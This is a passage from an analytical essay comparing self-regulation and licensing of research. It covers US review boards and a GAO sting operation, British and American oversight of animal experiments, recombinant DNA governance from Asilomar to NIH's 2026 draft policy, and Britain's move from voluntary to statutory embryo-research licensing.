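A board's refusal is binding, and trials of experimental drugs and devices cannot lawfully begin without its approval. This resembles licensing, but the system is still mandated self-regulation. The board usually belongs to the researcher's own university or is a company that the sponsor pays, and it can't fine or prosecute anyone. The institution gives the government an "assurance", a written promise to follow the rules, and the main penalty for breaking it is the loss of federal money. Privately funded research that doesn't involve a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fall outside the federal rules altogether. The FDA itself reviews trials of new drugs and riskier devices,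 which brings that part of medicine closer to licensing.

### What happens when boards judge the same study

Studies run at several hospitals provide a natural test of review boards, because each hospital's board has traditionally reviewed the same protocol. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011) collects the results of several such studies. Rice, an anaesthesiologist, thinks that boards hold up good research, but the figures come from other people's work.

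In one study of the quality of cancer care, researchers already had approval from review boards at Harvard, the RAND research institute and the National Cancer Institute, but they also needed it from 65 participating institutions. Boards at 20 of these demanded changes to the protocol, which caused delays of more than a year, and 35 wanted a different consent form. Six required the researchers to get permission from a patient's doctor before contacting the patient. In a trial on Parkinson's disease, local review cost more than $100,000 and produced no substantive change to the protocol. About three-quarters of the changes to the consent form only added the institution's standard wording.

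The boards asked for such different things that many of their demands probably had little to do with the study's real dangers, though this doesn't show which boards were right. The delays also weaken the argument that self-regulation is faster than licensing. A study at 65 sites can be delayed at each one, whereas a national licence would take one decision.

Disagreement between review boards is more dangerous if a company can choose its board. In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched the FDA's published examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent their protocol to three commercial boards, which they chose because the boards required little initial paperwork.

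Two of the boards asked such searching questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, but there were none. A member of the other later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board unanimously approved it after minor edits and recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The investigators had told this board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Nobody there checked, although the FDA's public database showed no such clearance.

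A dishonest company could exploit this by applying to one board after another, because, as with the 20 laboratories, only the most lenient one has to approve.

The investigators also set up a fake board, with invented officials and a mailbox as its address, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent them a protocol involving invasive surgery, hoping to add a clinic to a trial already under way. The health department registered the fake board and accepted an assurance from the fake company. Its officials told the GAO that they didn't check whether such applications were true. The law required them to consider whether a board was adequate, but the director of the responsible office said he would need more staff to do it.

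The board that approved the fake study was a company called Coast IRB. It said that it had detected and reported the fraud itself, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* (2009), but if so, it did this after approving the study. With Congress watching, the FDA then sent the company a warning letter listing five "serious violations", and the company soon closed, as CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported.

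Boards have also failed in real trials. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of the serious side effects, but the board hadn't made sure that participants knew about them. The FDA later found that the board had repeatedly broken the rules.

When the GAO examined the subject again in 2023, the health department's office for human research was overseeing about 2,300 boards and aimed to carry out only three or four routine inspections a year. Neither that office nor the FDA had decided how to measure whether boards protect people. The case for boards therefore still rested largely on the kinds of study they should stop, almost fifty years after the National Research Act.

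### Licences in Britain, committees in America

Britain's Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876 banned painful experiments on living vertebrates unless the experimenter had a licence from the Home Secretary, the minister for internal affairs. The state still relied on scientists, because an application needed the signature of the head of a leading scientific or medical body. The licence mainly covered the person, until an act of 1986 replaced it with separate licences for the person, the project and the place.

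The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, part of the Home Office, runs the present system. An ethical review body at the researcher's institution first considers a project. A government inspector then weighs its likely benefits against the harm to the animals, normally within 40 working days, or 55 for a complex application. At the end of 2024 there were 134 licensed establishments, 2,315 active project licences and 13,311 personal ones. In Miller and Selgelid's terms this is governmental control, because the regulator is part of a ministry.

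The United States has no national licence for animal experiments. In 1985, after exposés of abuse at several federally funded laboratories, Congress and the Public Health Service made institutions set up committees to approve and monitor the work. Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, examined the committees at 21 leading institutions. On average, 67% of members were animal researchers and another 15% were vets. Only 10% came from outside the institution. Animal researchers also chaired 93% of the committees. Staff of the animal-rights group PETA co-wrote the study, but its figures come from rosters the institutions had filed with the government.

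Pippin, Bailey, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) write in *Institutional animal care and use committees* that a single committee member can now approve an animal research proposal at most American institutions. They also point out that researchers must consider alternatives to painful procedures but don't have to use them.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a project | A Home Office inspector, after local ethical review | A committee at the institution, or one of its members |
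| Alternatives to animals | Researchers must use one if it is scientifically satisfactory | Researchers must consider them for painful work on species that the Animal Welfare Act covers |
| What the main national figures count | Procedures, licences and confirmed breaches | Animals held or used, leaving out most mice and rats |

### A second opinion on 150 experiments

*Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) is the best-known test of the American committees. Plous and Herzog took 150 protocols that committees at 50 institutions had already judged, and had a second committee judge each one. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee rejected a protocol, the other had usually approved it. Reviewers also judged 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about why the work needed that kind and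 number of animals.

Hansen and colleagues note that the committees had approved 98% of their own protocols. This is the most striking figure, but it also makes the main result harder to interpret. If the home committees approved about 147 of the 150 protocols, the second committees had only about three refusals to match. With so few refusals, a statistical test could easily miss some real agreement.

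The committees' ratings of separate aspects of each protocol are better evidence. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, explains that Plous and Herzog also compared these ratings. The committees disagreed significantly about everything except how much pain the animals would probably feel, the only aspect with detailed written criteria. Rebecca Dresser found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, in 1989, when she gave four invented protocols to 32 committees. They mostly agreed on the need to reduce pain but agreed less about whether the work was justified.

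So committees can be fairly consistent when told what to measure. They have much more trouble deciding whether an experiment is worth doing, and not only in the United States. In *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 newer studies and found weaknesses in how committees weighed harms against benefits.

A home committee can approve 98% of protocols and still review them critically. Swedish committees approved the great majority of applications between 1989 and 2000, but they approved 18% only after changes, most of which made the procedures gentler. American committees may also improve protocols before voting on them. It is harder to explain why they rated their own institution's protocols so much more favourably than outsiders did. They may have known things about the laboratory that weren't in the written protocol, or they may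 have been lenient towards colleagues they saw regularly.

If committees at different institutions make largely unrelated mistakes, a second review from outside would catch many of them. That supports independent review, though another university's committee could do it instead of a government inspector.

### The British record

Britain publishes much better figures on breaches. In 2024 the regulator closed 146 confirmed cases at 45 establishments. In one case, staff removed and killed a mother whose unweaned pups then starved to death. The 146 cases involved 22,204 animals, of which 189 suffered more than brief, mild pain or distress as a result, down from 553 in 2023.

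The total number of animals is a poor guide to how bad a year was. A fault in one site's temperature and humidity controls accounted for 15,577 of the 22,204 animals, and only five of those came to harm. In 2023, a single case accounted for 102,775 of the 154,094 animals, according to Cruelty Free International, a campaign group.

Establishments themselves reported 69% of the cases as possible breaches, and another 25% came to light through reports that project licence holders must file when an experiment exceeds its limits. Inspectors found four cases, or 3%, during audits. They audited 68 establishments that year, usually for a single day, and gave advance notice of all but ten of the audits. Britain requires researchers to get permission from the state, but once the work starts it relies on them to report their own breaches, much as a committee system does. Unlike in a committee system,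 a British researcher who does not report a breach risks losing a licence.

That risk may not feel very serious. In 110 of the 146 cases, the only remedy was advice from an inspector. The rest brought 36 letters of reprimand and two formal compliance notices, but no suspended or revoked licences. Egan's September 2026 petition, *Launch a public inquiry into the regulation of animal experimentation*, states that breaches of the Act have led to no fines or prosecutions in ten years. Ayres and Braithwaite would approve of starting with persuasion, but their pyramid works only if people believe the regulator will escalate to harsher penalties.

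Hansard's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit* (2026) records similar complaints by MPs from several parties in February 2026. One said that the regulator had only 8.2 full-time-equivalent inspectors, but this figure omitted four more who worked on compliance. The minister, Sarah Jones, said that inspector numbers would reach 22 by March 2026, up from an average of 14.5 in 2023. She also accepted that there was an "important question" about whether the regulator made enough unannounced visits.

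The regulator's decisions are harder to examine than the breaches it handles. The Home Office publishes short summaries of projects but treats the full applications as confidential, and the 1986 Act forbids officials to disclose what researchers tell them in confidence. The Home Office had long refused to license cosmetics testing on animals, but quietly began to allow it again in 2019. When campaigners asked to see how it had weighed the harms and benefits, it refused.

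According to Gibson's *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around UK animal experiments is unlawful* (2026), a tribunal ruled in 2026 that the Home Office's blanket refusal to release information about animal experiments breached the right to information. Gibson, who was writing for the campaign group that brought the case, expected it to go to the Court of Appeal. The campaigners lost a similar dispute that year. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records the Information Commissioner's ruling that the Home Office could refuse, on health and safety grounds, even to confirm whether it held audit reports on a named site.

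In the cosmetics case, one office could use national licensing to stop a whole category of experiment across the country, which no American committee can do. The office could also reverse the policy without a public debate, and the public may learn little about such decisions.

### Why the two countries are hard to compare

Britain's 146 breaches and the American committees' 98% approval rate do not show which system works better, because the first is a count of rules broken after approval and the second is a measure of how often committees grant approval. Britain recorded one confirmed breach for roughly every 18,000 procedures in 2024, but this could be because laboratories were careful or because breaches went unreported.

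A comparable rate can't be calculated from American figures. Rise for Animals' *First Look* (2026) counted 995 facilities that together reported holding or using more than 1.9 million animals in 2025, over half of them fish. The Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover mice and rats bred for research, so facilities don't have to report them. In Britain, mice and rats made up 97% of the animals involved in breaches.

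The disagreement among American committees does not show that British inspectors would do better, because government officials can evidently take researchers on trust too. Switzerland, like Britain, licenses animal experiments, after reviewing a detailed protocol and weighing harms against benefits. Researchers there checked 1,277 applications for basic precautions against biased results and concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence of Scientific Rigor*.

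A British project needs approval from someone who doesn't work at the researcher's institution, and an American one generally doesn't. Outside approval is probably an advantage, since committees rated their own colleagues' work generously, but nobody has measured how much suffering it prevents. Varga found that researchers knew "almost nothing" about how well ethics committees protect animals. To find out, someone would have to send the same applications to British inspectors and American committees and follow what happened to the animals.

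## Recombinant DNA research after 1974

Review boards and the American committees on animal experiments were set up after scandals, but molecular biologists started to restrict their own work on recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, before anyone had come to harm. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium can copy the result. The biologists feared that such a bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or even cancer.

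### A pause that researchers asked for

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists, then put off that part of the work. Fredrickson (1991) tells this story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He ran NIH from 1975 to 1981, so he was not a neutral historian, but the episode fits what defenders of self-regulation predict, because other scientists heard about the experiment earlier than any inspector would have.

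The technique soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described an enzyme that could help researchers splice DNA from almost any source. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to hold off from two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new forms of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or to other viral DNA. The eleven signatories also asked NIH to consider setting up a committee to write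 guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The signatories included Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had as much to lose from a pause as anyone.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists "universally observed" the moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this is hard to confirm. But some researchers clearly gave up work they cared about. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop experiments he had already begun.

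Before the 1974 pause, Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was worried about some hybrid viruses he had studied, and persuaded the agency to share them only with scientists who signed an agreement to take precautions. Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it. Scientists kept to the 1974 pause better, probably because it lasted only seven months and few laboratories had mastered the technique.

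### Who came to Asilomar, and who didn't

The international meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg drew up the guest list. About 90 of the roughly 150 participants were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists. A few lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the end.

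Members of the public had no part in the decisions. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, also noticed that there were no ecologists with a global outlook, though one of the main fears was that new organisms would spread through the environment. In an open letter, Science for the People, a campaign group whose members included molecular biologists, doubted that the profession was capable of "wisely regulating this development alone" and called for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

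The organisers also kept the agenda narrow, concentrating on accidents and leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union, which sent five scientists, was then building up a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, wanted to avoid a government response. He warned the opening session that if the participants couldn't agree, they had nobody else to turn to. On the third evening, lawyers told them about negligence suits and the powers of the federal workplace safety agency. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalled the message in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* as a warning that "there would be others who would step in" if scientists weren't careful. Fredrickson thinks the lecture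 made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves.

The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, and at lunchtime the next day Berg called for a show of hands. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. He, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg were among the four or five who voted no. Watson had already called for an end to the moratorium without the strict categories that one working group proposed. He and Cohen were two of the eleven people who had signed the 1974 letter, and seven months later they were no longer willing to accept what the other signatories wanted.

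### Containment matched to risk

The meeting replaced the pause with a rule that safety measures should match the estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of safety measures.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
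| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | DNA from frogs or insects, if it makes nothing known to be dangerous |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure that keeps germs in; bacteria or carrier DNA that grow poorly outside the laboratory | DNA from mammals or from most animal viruses |
| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria and carrier DNA | Extending the drug resistance of the more virulent human pathogens |

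The most original idea was biological containment. Researchers would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, so that a spill would matter much less. The participants thought this could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, and agreed to share the strains freely. They still judged some experiments too dangerous to do for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

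The risk estimates were largely guesses, as the statement admitted. Researchers didn't know how well laboratory bacteria survived in nature, or whether foreign DNA would make them hardier. The scheme therefore depended on revising the levels as evidence came in.

### NIH's money, a city's law and Congress

NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976, after a public meeting, NIH issued full guidelines, which turned a promise among scientists into mandated self-regulation. Under the guidelines as they stood in 1980, researchers needed approval from their institution's biosafety committee before starting most experiments, and NIH could cut off funding for violations. NIH had a stake in the research it regulated, since it funded much of it and did some in its own laboratories.

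In the summer of 1976, after Harvard proposed building a laboratory for moderate-risk recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held crowded public hearings and imposed a local moratorium. It then appointed a review board of residents, most of whom had no background in the field. The board heard from scientists on both sides and recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council lifted the moratorium and passed an ordinance that made the NIH Guidelines, with some additions, legally binding on everyone in the city, including companies.

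The residents gave a fairly moderate answer when asked what risks were acceptable in their own neighbourhood. Their law also didn't drive the industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

Congress came close to doing the same for the whole country. According to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a federal bioethics commission, members had introduced two bills to regulate the research by March 1977 and introduced fourteen more over the next few years. People in Washington assumed a law would pass and were arguing about what it would say. None of the bills passed. Scientists lobbied against them, and new evidence was making the research look less dangerous.

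The bills failed, but they probably helped the Guidelines work. Researchers who found NIH's rules irritating had good reason to expect worse from Congress if they ignored them. NIH's control of grants also gave researchers a reason beyond conscience to comply from the beginning.

### How breaches came to light

The best-known breach of the Guidelines happened within a year. They allowed researchers to use a vector (the DNA that carries a foreign gene into a bacterium) only after NIH had certified it. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich at UCSF copied the rat insulin gene in a vector that NIH's committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the mistake on March 1. On March 19 he destroyed the bacteria on the advice of William Rutter, the head of his laboratory, who had discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. After NIH certified another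 vector on April 18, Ullrich repeated the work with it. The laboratory announced at a press conference on May 23 that it had copied the gene, but didn't mention the breach.

The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that October that scientists were asking how the UCSF group had finished in only five weeks under rules that were slowing a Harvard team. UCSF's review committee did not hear about the breach for months. NIH's leadership learned of it when a reporter from *Science* telephoned, although the deputy director had known since the spring. A Senate hearing followed. UCSF lost some bacteria and a few weeks of work, but seems to have suffered no serious penalty beyond embarrassment.

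The breach did not obviously make the work less safe. Cook-Deegan describes the certified replacement vector as technically inferior to the original and less safe, so Ullrich may have made the work slightly more dangerous by obeying the rule.

Martin Cline's breach in 1980 was deliberate and involved patients. Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat severe blood disorders by putting new genes into patients' blood-forming cells. In May 1979 he asked a UCLA committee to approve a trial. In July 1980, before the committee had decided, he treated patients in Israel and Italy who had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease.

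GAB (1982), the federal board that heard Cline's appeal, described how he bypassed the rules. An Israeli committee approved his plan after asking both UCLA and NIH whether it fell under the Guidelines. The written plan didn't include recombinant DNA, but Cline used some and told the Israeli doctors by telephone after he returned home. In Italy he had only the spoken approval of one division head. Back in California, he learned that the UCLA committee had rejected his original proposal because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

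Someone informed NIH, which wrote to UCLA on September 8, 1980, about a month before the story became public. An NIH committee concluded in May 1981 that Cline had broken the rules. From then on he needed NIH's approval for each new study on people and for any recombinant DNA work that the Guidelines covered. The agency also withheld $162,283 from one of his grants, which funded research on mouse cells. The appeal board upheld the decision in August 1982, two years after the experiments.

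Cline complained that the UCLA committee was slow, gave him no feedback and lacked expertise. The board replied that a faulty process didn't excuse ignoring it. Cline may well have been right about the committee, and his case shows how delay can tempt a researcher to look for a more lenient reviewer elsewhere. The penalties were serious for an ambitious academic, but NIH could only withhold money or attach conditions to it, whereas under the Australian Act described earlier, a researcher who works without a licence can be imprisoned.

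Cook-Deegan discusses another case, at Harvard, where recombinant DNA experiments went ahead without the required agreement with NIH. No one can say how many other breaches there were. In the UCSF and Cline cases, NIH's own checks found nothing, and its leaders relied on a journalist and an informant. This supports the idea that people close to the work see what inspectors miss, although it helped that those people were willing to talk to outsiders.

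### Companies and the British rule

Cline paid for the experiments on patients with non-federal money that UCLA administered. The Guidelines still applied, because an institution that took NIH support had to follow them in all its recombinant DNA research. A company with no NIH funding didn't have to follow them. This gap in coverage grew quickly. In 1976 Boyer had helped found Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially. NIH could invite such firms to comply, and they had reasons to, including fear of lawsuits and of action by Congress. But NIH had no grants to withhold from firms that refused.

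The failed bills would have closed this gap. In his *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, Latker, a government patent lawyer, warned universities that legislation then before Congress would affect all research plans in the field, even those without federal funding. He saw this as a problem because the government would hold plans it might not be able to keep confidential.

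In 1978 Britain used its workplace safety law to require anyone planning genetic manipulation, whether in a university or a company, to notify the Health and Safety Executive (the national workplace regulator) and an advisory group in advance. Trade unions had members on the advisory group, so laboratory workers had some say in the risks they ran. The regulator could send inspectors and stop dangerous work.

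Britain's duty to notify the state was still weaker than licensing, because researchers didn't generally need permission for the work. But it meant British officials could know about a risky experiment in a private laboratory, whereas American officials might not unless the company chose to report it or was in a place like Cambridge, Massachusetts. Neither country had a disaster, so their safety records don't show whether the British duty made anyone safer.

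### Good oversight or a small danger?

No recombinant laboratory bacterium has caused an epidemic of the kind people feared in 1974, probably mainly because the ordinary experiments were never very dangerous. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978, and research grew enormously over the following decades without the feared outbreaks. If strict containment had been preventing them, some should have appeared once it loosened.

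That evidence is much weaker for the most dangerous experiments. Researchers had deferred those or done them under tight containment, so the good record comes mostly from work that turned out to be fairly harmless. It is little evidence of how well the same committees would control a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge Asilomar by what people learned later, whether by crediting it for the absence of disasters or by calling it an overreaction because the hazard proved small. In 1975 even experts couldn't rule out something terrible, and a seven-month pause was a small burden in exchange for time to think. The years of heavy containment that followed were a greater burden, and some of that effort was probably wasted.

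NIH could change its rules easily, and amended them five times between December 1978 and November 1980. Unless it had left the technical detail to a regulator, a recombinant DNA law passed in 1977 might have been as hard to change as the 1958 ban on cancer-causing food additives, and might have kept scientists in needlessly expensive laboratories for a long time.

### Three readings of Asilomar

Berg came to see Asilomar as proof that scientists could govern themselves. He also thought such efforts have to come early, before companies dominate a field. He is right that the researchers raised the alarm and delayed their own research when nobody was forcing them to. But they governed themselves for only about seven months before NIH took over their rules.

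Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, call the first NIH Guidelines the start of four decades of successful self-regulation. They credit the scientists' concern for public health and a readiness to talk to outsiders that was "unprecedented (and thus far never replicated)". The lack of any replication should worry anyone who hopes to copy the model. The praise for openness fits the years after Asilomar better than the meeting itself, where participants never formally took up a letter asking for public involvement. "Self-regulation" also only loosely describes the guidelines, since a government agency issued them and could enforce them by withholding money.

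The historian Benjamin Hurlbut is much more critical. In a 2025 essay in *Science*, he argues that Asilomar's real legacy is a model in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return. He thinks this protected their autonomy in the short run but eventually bred "reactive distrust".

Some good evidence supports Hurlbut. Baltimore and his colleagues did want to keep control, and the years after the meeting were bitter. Protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977 sang "We shall not be cloned", and Cambridge's mayor complained that nobody had invited him to speak. It is harder to show that self-regulation caused the distrust. Many people would have feared genetic engineering whoever was in charge. Britain had given its rules a legal basis by 1978, yet its public still revolted fiercely against genetically modified food in the 1990s. Hurlbut's argument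 is strongest as a claim about who should have had a say, which doesn't depend on whether leaving people out made them angry.

The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to broaden the guest list. About 300 people came from 25 countries, including ethicists, artists and members of indigenous organisations, and they discussed newer worries such as mirror bacteria. They produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of voters. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that scientists in 1975 bound themselves to a promise that NIH could turn into rules, whereas the 2025 participants mostly asked other people to act, which gave regulators nothing comparable to enforce.

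A wider group will find it harder to agree. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told WBHM that so few people did such work in 1975 that it could be kept more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread. The 1975 agreement may therefore have depended on the small, closed community that Hurlbut criticises.

### The NIH rules in 2026

The Guidelines still bind institutions that receive NIH support for recombinant DNA research, and NIH has continued to revise them. After the Cline case, NIH's advisory committee began to review gene therapy trials. NIH (2019) stopped registering those trials, saying that other regulators already collected the same information. NIH (2024) added requirements for work on gene drives, which make a gene spread through a population faster than normal inheritance would.

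In August 2026 NIH released a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines, a much larger change, with comments open until October 19. *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending oversight from genetically modified organisms to natural human pathogens, toxins and prions, but dropping modified plants. Institutions would need NIH to approve a written assurance, valid for up to four years. They would also have to post all their incident reports online, and a new national centre would analyse data on accidents and near misses. If it works, researchers might finally be able to measure how often containment fails.

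The draft also loosens some controls. NIH's comparison (2026) shows that a single committee member could approve several classes of lower-risk experiment, which the current rules forbid. Local committees could also lower the containment for agents in the second of four risk groups without asking NIH. These changes are a sensible use of reviewers' time if most of this work is as safe as the record since 1978 suggests and reviewers sort the experiments correctly.

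Under the draft, the penalty would still be the loss of funding. Companies without NIH money would still be outside the rules, though the draft encourages them to follow its principles. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) gives the fall of 2026 as the planned date for a final policy, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The policy would not take effect until six months after publication. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the Guidelines remain in force until then, alongside separate and stricter federal rules for the most dangerous pathogen research.

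## Embryo research in Britain: a voluntary authority replaced by a statutory one

Unlike American recombinant DNA researchers, who avoided a national law, British embryo researchers asked for one. A voluntary body licensed their work from 1985, and a statutory authority took over in 1991.

In July 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and place an embryo in the womb. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs, and scientists wanted to study the spares. Opponents thought that destroying an embryo was wrong in itself, and hardly anyone feared an accident. Careful laboratory practice therefore could not have satisfied the opponents, and scientists had no special expertise on the moral question.

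### Why the Warnock Committee wanted a law

In 1982 the government appointed a committee under Mary Warnock, a philosopher, to recommend a policy. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. According to The British Academy's *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years*, opponents of IVF, embryo research and surrogacy outnumbered supporters by 50 to one in the letters the committee received.

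The committee published its findings as the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock Report. Warnock wrote that the proposals dealt with how "public policy, rather than the individual conscience" should respond to the new techniques. The committee wanted a licensing authority independent of government, health authorities and research institutions. Doctors and scientists would sit on it, but a lay person would chair it, so that the public could trust it not to favour the profession. The committee called the authority "by far the most urgent" of its recommendations because the others could have no practical effect until it existed. Using an embryo without permission would be a crime.

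The committee also had to decide how long researchers could keep an embryo alive. It admitted that development is continuous, with no obvious biological stopping point, but it wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. If pain had been the only concern, the limit could have been about 22 days after fertilisation, when the neural tube begins to close, or even later. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, and the British Medical Association suggested 14.

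The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a heap of cells that appears at about day 15 and marks the start of the embryo's individual development. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, so it is hard to say that one particular individual exists.

A limit in days is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can check dates far more reliably than judge whether an experiment shows enough respect for human life. At the time, the limit ruled out nothing that scientists could already do. Hansard (1988), Parliament's official record, reports Lord Rea, a doctor, telling the House of Lords that nobody had yet grown a human embryo in the laboratory for more than eight or nine days.

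Even with this limit, the committee split. Three members wanted no destructive research on embryos, and another four objected to creating embryos for research. Only nine of the 16 supported the final recommendation, which allowed both.

### A licence with no law behind it

Parliament took six years to pass a law. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes government money for research, and the RCOG set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority. AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, an archive catalogue entry, dates this to March 1985 and describes how the authority worked. A centre submitted its research proposals, members of the authority normally visited, and the authority then decided whether to grant a licence. It licensed infertility treatment as well as research.

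The membership listed in Hansard (1985) looks fairly close to what Warnock's committee had asked for. The chair, Dame Mary Donaldson, was a lay person. The MRC and the RCOG each nominated four members, all doctors or scientists, and jointly nominated a social psychologist, a theologian, a former ombudsman and the actress Susan Hampshire. With five lay members out of 13, the authority was much broader than the group that voted at Asilomar.

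But the authority wasn't independent. The MRC, which also funded embryo research, housed it in MRC offices and paid for it, with a contribution from the RCOG. One MRC nominee, Anne McLaren, directed an MRC laboratory, and one RCOG nominee was the college's president. Both had served on Warnock's committee.

The authority was cheap to run, with a total cost of £82,000 in 1985–86 and an estimated £79,000 the following year (Hansard, 1986). It had no legal power, so a clinic could refuse to apply for a licence, or carry on after losing one, without breaking any law.

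### The clinic that broke the limit

The clearest case of defiance involved treatment rather than research. Ian Craft worked at the Wellington Hospital in London, which had the world's biggest IVF clinic. Some doctors thought that transferring more embryos improved a patient's chance of pregnancy, but it also made twins and triplets more likely, which increased the risks for the mother and babies. The guidelines allowed no more than four eggs or embryos. Craft argued vehemently against such limits and exceeded them, and in 1987 his clinic briefly lost its licence, according to Craig's obituary *Craft, Ian Logan* (2019). Craig attributes the guidelines to the statutory authority, but it didn't exist yet in 1987, when the voluntary authority licensed clinics.

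The voluntary authority punished at least one breach by a prominent clinic. But Craft had left the National Health Service in 1985, and the MRC had no grant to withhold from a private clinic. The authority could only damage the clinic's reputation.

It is hard to say how often the Voluntary Licensing Authority refused or withdrew a licence. AIM25 mentions a 1999 agreement to destroy unsuccessful applications. If that agreement covered applications to the authority, its refusals may be impossible to count.

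Embryo researchers seem to have had a good reputation. In the 1988 Lords debate, Lord Ennals, who supported their work, praised their "deep sense of responsibility". The Duke of Norfolk wanted to ban destructive research, but even he called the self-regulation "very genuine". He objected to what the voluntary authority permitted, so perfect compliance with its rules would not have satisfied him.

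### Powell's bill

Researchers had a strong reason to behave well, because the House of Commons had recently voted for a bill that would have stopped their work. In February 1985 Enoch Powell, a former health minister, brought forward the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. The bill would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient, and required a minister's permission for IVF. MPs gave it a second reading, which is approval in principle, by 238 votes to 66.

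Peter Braude, a scientist whose research the bill would have outlawed, recalled in a 2023 talk that scientists and doctors sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night, writing briefs for friendly MPs. At the final stage, he said, opponents of the bill spoke for so long that it ran out of time. The talk was reported by the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research. Embryo research survived because of lobbying and a parliamentary tactic, and the new voluntary authority contributed little.

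The scientists still needed something more secure. The government's 1986 consultation on legislation drew almost 200 detailed replies. About 70% favoured an independent licensing authority, 6% wanted direct control by a minister and 3% preferred voluntary control. The Voluntary Licensing Authority itself was among the 70%. Earl Jellicoe, the MRC's chairman, told the Lords in 1988 that both he and the scientists agreed with a colleague who had called the subject "too important a matter to be left to scientists".

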